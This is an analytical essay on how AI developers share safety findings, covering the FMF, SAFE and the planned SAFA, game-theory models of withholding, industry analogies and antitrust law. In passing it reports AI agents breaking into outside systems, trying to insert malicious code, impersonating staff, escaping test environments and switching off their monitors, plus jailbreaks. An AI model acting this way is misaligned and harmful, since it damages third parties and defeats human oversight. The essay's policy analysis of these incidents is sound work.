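The number of possible incidents makes early warning harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an independent evaluator would consider a problem, according to Axios reporting relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the firms. Meserole wants sharing channels to favor meaningful information over volume, and no engineer could read tens of thousands of accounts of odd behavior. However, if each firm sends only what it considers important, an escape that its staff mistook for a glitch will never reach the others. Members could instead log such events in a common format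 and use software to look for matches, as banks do with malicious addresses.

Incident reports that a member must send to officials would not automatically reach the other members. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

### Developers and testers outside the agreement

The agreement leaves out several developers of advanced models, including xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. All five receive low marks for openness in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its information-sharing grades, based on ten indicators, are:

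| Developer | FMF member | Information-sharing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI | No | D |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | No | D- |

The members get better grades, but the FMF may not have made them more open, since firms that were already willing to share had more reason to join. Meta is a member too, and its D+ is much closer to the nonmembers' grades than to Anthropic's.

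A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on Grok, but xAI is not a member of the FMF and gets no warning through it. If Anthropic and OpenAI block the technique, an attacker can switch to a model that is still vulnerable. The FMF said in February that it intended to try voluntary sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

Members accuse DeepSeek of copying their models' abilities, and they use the FMF to gather evidence of this. That will make it difficult to share safety information with Chinese firms. DeepSeek would have little reason to tell the FMF about its own weaknesses, or members to trust it with theirs.

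Even an exchange that included every large developer would miss some risks. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, as Matias and Zhang recount. People who run such models at home don't have to report anything to the developers. Matias and Zhang also note that hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were in circulation by early 2026. The businesses that deploy these tools may see failures that the large developers never do.

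The people who test models are another missing source. Besides the cases involving Irregular, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. In October, during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents reached no private data. This was three months after the Hugging Face attack, so news of the earlier cases was evidently not enough to prevent another. Such testers work with models from several developers, so they may notice a common fault before any one developer does.

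### SAFE and the planned standards authority

Two later designs would fill some of these gaps. On July 27, 2026, less than a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 founding members, including Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among them. Forkast says the four declined to join, but the headline of Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* says OpenAI wasn't invited.

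On August 4 members of the alliance published their proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, explained that the industry had no widely adopted way to share operational failures confidentially. The FMF's exchange had been running for 16 months by then, but it served six firms and its categories barely cover operations.

SAFE would suit the break-ins much better. The draft covers near misses as well as incidents, and its reviews would cover not only the model but also the test environment, the monitoring, the people in charge and outside suppliers. A firm that reported the Irregular problem would not have to argue that a misconfigured network was a "capability of concern". SAFE could also turn what it learned into tests and detection rules for anyone to use. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine,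 expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails.

The draft also calls for "timely notification" of any organization that an incident affects. The effect would depend on the deadline. If SAFE had required firms to give notice within three days of discovering a break-in, the Australian government might have learned of the June 18 break-in months before the public did. Little would change if each firm could decide what was timely. A deadline that starts at discovery would also put no pressure on a firm to check its logs more often.

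SAFE's larger problem is that the four developers whose models carried out the best-known break-ins were not among its founders. Its members do include Microsoft, which also belongs to the FMF, and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok. Participating firms could report what rogue agents did to their systems, but without the developers they could rarely explain why the agents did it.

The other design comes from three of those missing developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SAFA as modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. SAFA's rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors.

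The Information, which broke the story in September 2026, reported only that the firms hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also describes it as a plan. The name was provisional, and the organizers were still considering candidates for chief executive. This evidence doesn't support claims that SAFA has already launched.

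| | FMF agreement | SAFE | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Six large developers | More than 120 technology organizations | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What it does or would do | Exchanges information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Analyzes incidents and near misses and issues guidance | Sets standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Stage | Running since March 2025 | Draft published in August 2026 | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
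| Who is missing | xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, when the alliance began | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first |

SAFA might not pool anything itself, but a rule about how to report incidents could still greatly help a pool, because firms that define an escape the same way can add up their counts. Certified auditors could also check a firm's logs for incidents it had failed to report, which nobody is known to do for the FMF. But the planners had not settled what SAFA could do to a firm that refused. FINRA's rules bind brokers because federal law requires most of them to join FINRA and a federal agency oversees it. No federal law would require firms to join SAFA, and no federal agency would oversee it.

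The three firms originally wanted federal oversight, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that draws on The Information's reporting. That plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three firms to agree on standards among themselves first. The article adds that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, if its founders decide which models need testing. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organization would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new body.

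## Why firms hold information back, and what makes them contribute

Setting up a body to collect reports of safety problems doesn't give firms a reason to submit them. Suppose a developer finds that its coding agent sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Other developers would like to know, because their agents may do the same, but the developer that found the problem has at least three motives for keeping quiet.

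Firms hold information back partly because reports take work to prepare. Engineers have to reproduce the behavior and describe it well enough for another firm to test for it, and lawyers have to approve the text.

A developer may also hold back a report for fear of losing its lead over rivals. The report may reveal how the agent works, and it lets competitors fix the same fault without paying to find it. The developer might even profit if competitors never fix the fault, because some customers who leave a rival after a failure will switch to the developer.

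The third motive for holding information back is fear of exposure. A customer who lost data could use the report in a lawsuit, a regulator could open an investigation, or a journalist could get a copy. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases that would worry contributors. In January 2003, a software security firm accused CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting internet security problems, of passing its findings to outsiders, including potential competitors, and cut ties with it. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

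These motives need different remedies. A standard form makes a report easier to write but doesn't reduce the risk of sending it. De-identification, as in ASIAS, reduces exposure, but rivals can still use the technical lesson. The FMF limits what recipients may do with shared information, which helps protect a firm's lead over its rivals but doesn't compensate firms for the staff time that sharing takes.

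### A toy model of six firms

Suppose six firms each make one safety finding per round. A firm that shares a finding loses 4 units of value, through any mix of staff time, lost competitive lead and legal risk, and each of the other five firms gains 1 unit. These numbers are invented.

Sharing a finding costs a firm 4 and gives each of the other five firms a benefit of 1. If all six share, each receives 5 and ends up 1 ahead. But a firm receives the others' findings whether or not it shares its own, so it saves 4 by withholding. Every firm has the same incentive, so none of them shares.

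The firms could agree to shut out anyone who doesn't contribute. A firm that withholds then gets nothing, while one that contributes along with the other five nets 1. This works only if nearly everyone takes part. With four other contributors a firm breaks even, and with three it loses 1, so a firm that expects the others to hold back will hold back too. A larger pool is easier to start. In a pool of 45 firms with the same costs and benefits, a firm would gain by contributing once it expected five others to do so.

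Shutting out non-contributors also requires the others to know who they are. Suppose the firms play many rounds and permanently exclude any member they catch withholding. Let q be the chance that they catch it, and δ the weight that a firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. Membership brings a gain of 1 in every future round, which is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ) today. A firm that withholds saves 4 at once and loses that future with probability q, so it will share only if

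qδ/(1−δ) ≥ 4

If the others always catch a withholder (q = 1), δ has to be at least 0.80 for firms to share. If they catch one in four, it has to be at least 0.94, and if they catch one in ten, about 0.98. If they never catch anyone, no firm shares, however patient it is.

The required weights are per round, so firms that exchange findings often can meet them more easily. For firms that exchange monthly, a weight of 0.94 per month compounds to about 0.48 over a year, which even an impatient firm might meet. Firms with something to exchange only once a year need a weight of 0.94 per year. Banks see new attacks every day, but an AI developer may rarely have a serious finding to report.

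The cost of sharing also varies from one finding to another. Suppose sharing one finding would cost a firm 12 because it would invite a lawsuit. With a δ of 0.9, the firm values its future membership at 9. If the other members always caught withholding, the firm would share every ordinary finding, but it would rather be expelled than share this one.

The chance of being caught, q, also depends on the finding. If a jailbreak spreads online, the other members may later discover that one firm had known about it for months. If an agent switches off its monitor in an internal test and does no damage, the only evidence is in the firm's logs and its employees' memories. For many near misses, q is therefore close to zero, and the other members can't punish a firm for withholding a finding they don't know exists.

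Even when the members catch an offender, expelling it may do them too much harm. If the six firms expel one, each of the remaining five receives 4 and gives up 4, so the pool is no longer worth the effort. They will be tempted to forgive the offender, and an offender who expects this has little to fear. In a pool of 45, expelling one member reduces each remaining firm's net gain only from 40 to 39. Expulsion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A developer that no longer receives warnings about jailbreaks can't protect its models as well, and criminals can use those models against anyone.

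### When rivals want to share

A firm may gain by withholding information even if sharing costs it nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show why in a model of two firms that each spend money to protect data. Spending reduces the chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. Each firm can share a fraction of what it learns, which benefits its partner much as extra spending would. Each tries to minimize its spending plus its expected losses from breaches. Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out commercial rivalry by assuming that neither firm wins or loses customers when the other has a breach.

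In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm exactly as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose that each of two firms, A and B, would spend 10 by itself. The formulas then give these amounts:

| Who shares half of what it learns | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only B | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

Both firms get the same protection in all three rows. When both share, each spends a third less to get it. If A then stops sharing, B has to go back to spending 10, and A gains because it benefits from half of that spending. B gains nothing by sharing once A has stopped, and Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share without added incentives.

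They also show that sharing doesn't necessarily improve security. If someone can enforce sharing at no expense, it always reduces each firm's total costs, but firms may respond by spending less on protection. In one example, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%.

They propose that the sharing body charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy. The subsidy equals the losses the partner would expect if both firms shared everything and spent the ideal amount. A firm whose silence leads to a breach at its partner then pays for the damage. When both firms behave ideally, the charges and subsidies cancel out on average. But the body would have to measure every loss and know how vulnerable each firm was, and firms are reluctant to give it that information. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said their company told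 nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

Gal-Or and Ghose reintroduce rivalry and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms with competing products each decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares can lose customers if news of its breaches leaks, but customers who know that the two firms are cooperating may have more confidence in both products. The firms choose to share if this gain in confidence is large enough. If sharing instead reduces demand for the partner's product, neither firm shares anything.

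Firm A has a reason to increase demand for rival B's product, because B will then charge more and A can raise its own price without losing as many customers. The incentive is stronger when the products are close substitutes, because those firms suffer most from a price war. It is also stronger for large firms, which earn the higher price on more sales. If one firm commits before the other, both share more than if they decided at the same time. Even so, neither firm shares everything, because at some point the risk of a leak outweighs the gain.

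Firms have less incentive to share information that lowers a rival's cost of making each additional sale. For example, if one AI developer told another how to halve a safety filter's computing cost per query, the other could cut its prices.

Both models are mathematical arguments, presented without tests against data from real firms. Whether AI developers meet Gal-Or and Ghose's main condition depends on how customers react to bad news. A bank that reads about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face may put off buying agents from anyone, in which case all developers gain by preventing another such incident. If the bank instead switches to Anthropic, Anthropic benefits from OpenAI's trouble and has less reason to help. Customers can also see that a firm has joined a confidential exchange but not what it shares there, so a firm can reassure them by joining and still contribute very little.

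### Responsible Care relied on promises

Chemical companies had a strong reason to cooperate after 1984, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that associations had imposed them only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

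The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste without specifying an amount. Each year a firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the assessments, and in the program's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

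King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

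Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox found no sign that the program helped members improve faster. In their basic statistical models, members improved more slowly than nonmembers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms, so this is only weak evidence that the program did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% across the industry during the period, so a member could truthfully announce a large reduction that Responsible Care had not caused.

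King and Lenox suggest that the program made firms look alike to outsiders, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the reputation of cleaner members.

Perhaps the firms that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce, which would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because a firm joins as a whole, local pressure on its plant in New Jersey may bring its Louisiana plant into the program, but that pressure shouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. The researchers therefore used conditions at a firm's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the firm's own reasons for joining.

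Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership didn't reduce pollution relative to plant size, which they measured by number of employees because output data were unavailable. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution for their size than comparable plants. The average plant was reducing this figure by 6% a year, so the effect of membership was equivalent to losing at least a year's reduction. The method could mislead if cleaning up one plant made it much cheaper for a firm to clean up its others, although the study included statistical checks for this.

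Responsible Care was mainly a code of conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about pooling. But its members also met regularly to exchange advice on reducing pollution, and neither study detected a resulting improvement. The researchers could check this only because the law required both members and nonmembers to report their emissions. AI developers don't report their incidents to any comparable public inventory.

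The chemical program introduced outside certification in 2002. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business and written by Lenox's co-author on the emissions study, says that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The more successful programs often have third parties check compliance.

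### INPO had inspectors and a regulator behind it

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees draws on well over 100 interviews to describe the industry's appalling safety practices before the accident and the changes that followed, and he presents INPO as a powerful force behind them. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators.

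INPO sends experienced teams to inspect operators' plants, so it doesn't rely on what operators choose to report. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and an executive with a poor result has to face colleagues whose businesses could suffer from the next accident. A bad assessment can also make a plant's insurance more expensive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can go further and close a plant. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one of the cases it ordered a shutdown.

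In the toy model, inspections raise q and the regulator raises the penalty. A firm with a δ of 0.8 values its future membership at 4. If the chance of being caught is one in four, withholding saves the firm 4 for an expected loss of only 1, so it withholds. An additional penalty of 12 would change its mind, because the expected loss would rise to a quarter of 16, which is 4. Six rivals would struggle to impose a penalty that large on one of their own, but the NRC can cost an operator far more by closing a plant.

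The drawback of this arrangement is that operators have more to fear from talking openly to INPO's inspectors if they expect INPO to pass its findings to the NRC. The electricity industry's sharing center keeps its staff away from enforcement staff for that reason. INPO seems to have handled the problem by going to the regulator very rarely. It still works closely with the NRC, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019).

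It's hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Interviews can show how people in the industry changed their behavior, but not what would have happened without INPO. The accident also brought heavy pressure from government and the public. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt such programs at about the same time, which leaves researchers without a good comparison group.

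### The objection that nuclear operators barely compete

When INPO began, most US utilities sold electricity at prices that regulators approved, to customers who had no other supplier, so one utility could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. King and Lenox list this lack of competition as one of the reasons INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

The objection is a good one, but it applies to only one of the three motives, protecting a commercial lead. Nuclear operators had little lead to protect, but they still had to spend time on reports and had plenty to fear from regulators, lawsuits and the press. INPO is therefore useful evidence that inspections and a regulator in the background can overcome the fear of exposure, but it provides little evidence of what would make a firm give up a technical advantage.

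Airlines are a better guide to that question because they compete on the same routes and still pool flight data through ASIAS. But passengers seldom choose an airline because of its approach speeds at one runway, so a carrier gives up little competitive advantage by sharing them. Sharing is a greater competitive risk for AI developers than for airlines or nuclear operators, because explaining why an agent misbehaved may require a developer to reveal how it trained the agent, and rivals could use that to build a better product.

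### Which conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 130 to 160 chemical producers | Few | Six, with several developers outside |
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Partly, since customers can switch |
| Little competition | No | Yes, at the start | No |
| Someone checks what members report | No | INPO's own inspectors | Nobody known to do so |
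| Penalty for holding back | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, action by the NRC | None made public |

The FMF has few members, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which should help them cooperate. They also share some reputational risk, since the break-ins of 2026 involved models from several of them.

The missing conditions are the ones that most clearly separated INPO from Responsible Care. Outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute come closest to INPO's inspectors, but they can see how a model behaves in their own tests and not the developer's logs. Auditors with access to those logs would raise q.

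Peer pressure would be the easiest condition to add. Every quarter, the FMF could tell its members' chief executives how many findings each firm had shared and how long it had waited to share them. This reporting would need no new law, but a simple count would encourage firms to send trivial findings. The results would have to reach the chief executives, not just the FMF's board, because board members mostly come from policy and public affairs and probably can't order an engineering team to spend a week writing up a failed test.

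Regulators put only limited pressure on firms to share while California's reporting threshold is too high to cover even the Hugging Face attack. Victims can make up for some of this by going public, because a developer then gains little by staying silent about what its agents did. But victims can't expose misbehavior that stays on a developer's own servers.

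## What antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other

AI developers also cite antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on, as a reason for sharing less than they could. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this request and argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers even if their fears are not well founded. Officials could address unfounded fears by explaining the rules, but only Congress could remove a real prohibition.

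### How courts judge an exchange of information

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, so the Supreme Court has limited it to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category.

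Courts judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the arrangement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The firms can then show that it also benefits competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

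Courts usually judge an exchange of information between competitors under the rule of reason, unless it is part of an agreement to fix prices or a similar agreement. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), which concerned plasterboard makers who checked one another's prices, the Supreme Court said that even exchanging price data does not always harm competition. It told courts to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

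There also has to be an agreement, so Anthropic could delay a model by six months and announce the delay publicly, provided that it had not arranged this with its rivals. An arrangement between firms to exchange information can itself be an illegal agreement if it harms competition. The messages they exchange can also be evidence of a hidden agreement about something else, such as prices.

The danger is greater in a market with few sellers. Suppose a developer is rushing to release a model in March because it expects a rival's in April, then learns that the rival won't be ready until September. It can now wait too, and customers get the model months later even though nobody promised to delay. With 50 developers, one rival's date would matter much less. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends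 strongly toward concentration, because training a model costs a great deal and serving each additional customer costs little. The FMF's small size may help its members cooperate, but it also makes exchanges among them legally riskier.

Courts are most suspicious when competitors share information about current or future prices, costs, output and plans, especially if it is confidential and identifies individual firms. Totals and old figures are safer because rivals can't easily use them to coordinate. Two recent appeals rulings depended on whether pricing software combined confidential data from competitors, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). One of them, in July 2026, revived a case against casino hotels that had allegedly fed confidential pricing data into shared software. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, had said in May that "software cannot launder collusion".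 Using a neutral data steward such as MITRE would not protect airlines either if it advised them on what fares to charge.

To calculate failure rates, safety pools need one commercially sensitive figure from each firm, its number of sessions, which shows roughly how much business it is doing. A steward can collect these counts and release only the combined rate. If it also released the total number of sessions, each firm in a pool of six could subtract its own count and learn its five rivals' combined count. In a pool of two, each firm could learn its rival's exact count.

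### Why safety does not excuse a restraint

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and then do inferior work, which could make buildings and bridges dangerous.

The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 without deciding whether low bids led to dangerous work. It held that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, so firms can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

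AI developers therefore can't justify competing less by arguing that competition makes them careless, but they can argue that sharing a jailbreak helps each of them sell a safer product while they compete as hard as before. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous answers from antitrust experts, one contributor warns against letting antitrust agencies weigh lost competition against gains in safety. The contributor thinks the 1978 decision arguably rules this out and that the agencies have no expertise in safety.

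The rule has a drawback if competition is part of the danger. Vipra and Korinek warn that competitive pressure could lead developers to release models too quickly and spend less on safety research. Congress could address this by requiring every developer to pass certain tests before releasing a model, which would slow developers down without their having to agree on anything among themselves. Another of the Chamber's contributors prefers regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers have shown they can't be relied on to put safety first.

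### When carmakers cooperated on pollution controls

Enforcers have reason to be wary when rivals cooperate for the public good. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Smog in Los Angeles had made car exhaust a political issue, and the manufacturers had worked together since the 1950s on devices to reduce emissions. They had agreed to share patents on these devices without royalties, which should have spread improvements quickly.

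The department alleged that the carmakers had also agreed not to compete over the devices and to install them only on agreed dates. A manufacturer gains little by inventing something first if every competitor gets the invention at the same time and none may use it early. The carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside companies, which brought the requirement forward by a year. The carmakers then equipped their 1966 models with their own controls.

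The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It barred the carmakers from conspiring to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchanges of confidential information about the technology. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing and there was no trial, so the case doesn't prove that cooperation caused the delay. But they moved quickly once outsiders had devices to sell, which suggests that they could have moved faster before.

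In July 2021 the European Commission ruled that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on exhaust cleaning in diesel cars, and all three admitted taking part. The firms had held regular technical meetings about cars that inject a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the firms agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

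The Commission objected to only some of the joint work. It told the firms they could standardize the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together.

AI developers could cross the same line. Customers would benefit if all the FMF's members used one test of how long a skilled attacker needs to break a model's safeguards. But suppose the members then agreed that 10 hours was enough and that none of them would offer more. A developer that could have reached 100 hours would have no reason to try. Sharing could have a milder effect even without an agreement, since a developer that learns its rivals' safeguards are weak may feel less pressure to improve its own.

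### Protection for sharing cyber threats

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. A bank can therefore send its rivals the address of a fake login page with little antitrust risk. Rules such as FS-ISAC's ban on recommending boycotts help keep members' other discussions lawful.

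A firm with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a program for exchanging cybersecurity information. The 2014 statement built on that letter. A letter covers only the plan the firm described, and the department can change its mind.

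Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts firms from antitrust liability for sharing cybersecurity information with one another (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015*, 2025). A policy statement only tells firms what the agencies intend to do, but an antitrust exemption also binds the courts, so it defeats suits by customers and rivals. The exemption does not cover fixing prices, organizing boycotts or exchanging information about prices, customers or future competitive plans.

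Other parts of the Act address firms' fear of exposure by protecting them from certain other lawsuits over sharing, exempting the information from freedom-of-information requests and preserving its status as a trade secret. The Act also restricts how regulators may use what firms share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

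Congress gave the Act a life of ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods:

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force |
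| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiration date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so it covered both gaps. The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but its protection ends after December 11 unless Congress renews it again.

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a defense bill passed by the House would extend the Act through 2035. In early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) calls Senate homeland security committee chair Rand Paul a roadblock to a long renewal because he wants the bill to address free speech. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse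 for software flaws found by AI, depends on the Act's protections. The House bill would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, but those provisions might not help a developer whose model behaved deceptively during a test.

### The withdrawn guidelines

For other kinds of collaboration, firms used to rely on guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. According to the think tank American Action Forum, the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated methods and did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. The agencies had already withdrawn some older statements written for health care. Firms in other industries had also used those statements because they described "safety zones", conditions under which the agencies were unlikely to object.

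The safety zone for surveys of prices and costs required that a third party run the survey, that the data be more than three months old, and that each published figure combine data from at least five contributors, none of whom accounted for more than 25% of it. Six AI developers would meet the minimum of five, but one large developer could easily account for more than a quarter of all sessions. Jailbreak reports that are three months old may also arrive too late to prevent much harm. An exchange outside the zone could still be legal, and data on jailbreaks are far less sensitive than data on prices. But the conditions gave lawyers a checklist, and the agencies have not replaced it.

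In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on new guidance. The department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, complained that the "abrupt withdrawal" of earlier guidance had left firms without any. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, wanted more certainty about standards and safety testing.

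The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By late November they appear to have issued neither a replacement nor any specific guidance on AI safety. Leadership changes may have slowed the work. Assefi left in June, and the nominee for the permanent job was still awaiting a Senate vote in late September, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights*.

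### Four messages between AI developers

Without new guidance, developers have to apply the general rules themselves. Suppose one of them is thinking of sending its rivals four messages:

| Message | What the rivals learn | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | How an attack works and how to block it | Low |
| Test results for an unreleased model | A danger to look for, and perhaps how good the next product is | Depends on the details |
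| A planned release date | When to expect new competition | High |
| A proposal that all delay training | That they can slow down without falling behind | Highest, and possibly illegal per se |

The jailbreak is much like the technical information that the 2014 statement covers. It may also qualify for the exemption in the 2015 Act, but that concerns threats to computer systems and the data on them. A prompt that gets a model to break into a network fits the exemption better than one that gets it to explain how to make a pathogen, even though the pathogen could be more dangerous. Sharing the pathogen prompt would still carry little antitrust risk, because rivals can't use it to raise prices or reduce output.

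Test results are harder to classify. Suppose a developer reports that a model due next spring escaped its test environment in 3 of 100 trials, scored 92% on a programming test and cost half as much to run as its predecessor. Only the escape rate helps rivals protect people. The developer could leave out the programming score, running cost and release date, and send the escape rate only to the other firms' safety staff.

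To reproduce the escapes, rivals may need to know how the developer trained the model, so the exchange could not always leave out everything sensitive. The firms could then argue that the exchange makes all their products safer and that revealing less would not achieve this. The rule of reason allows that argument, and the firms would be more likely to win it if they had recorded why each detail was necessary.

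Knowing a competitor's product launch date seldom helps anyone fix a safety problem. Developers sometimes need to agree on when to publish a security flaw so that everyone can repair it first, but they can do this without discussing launch dates.

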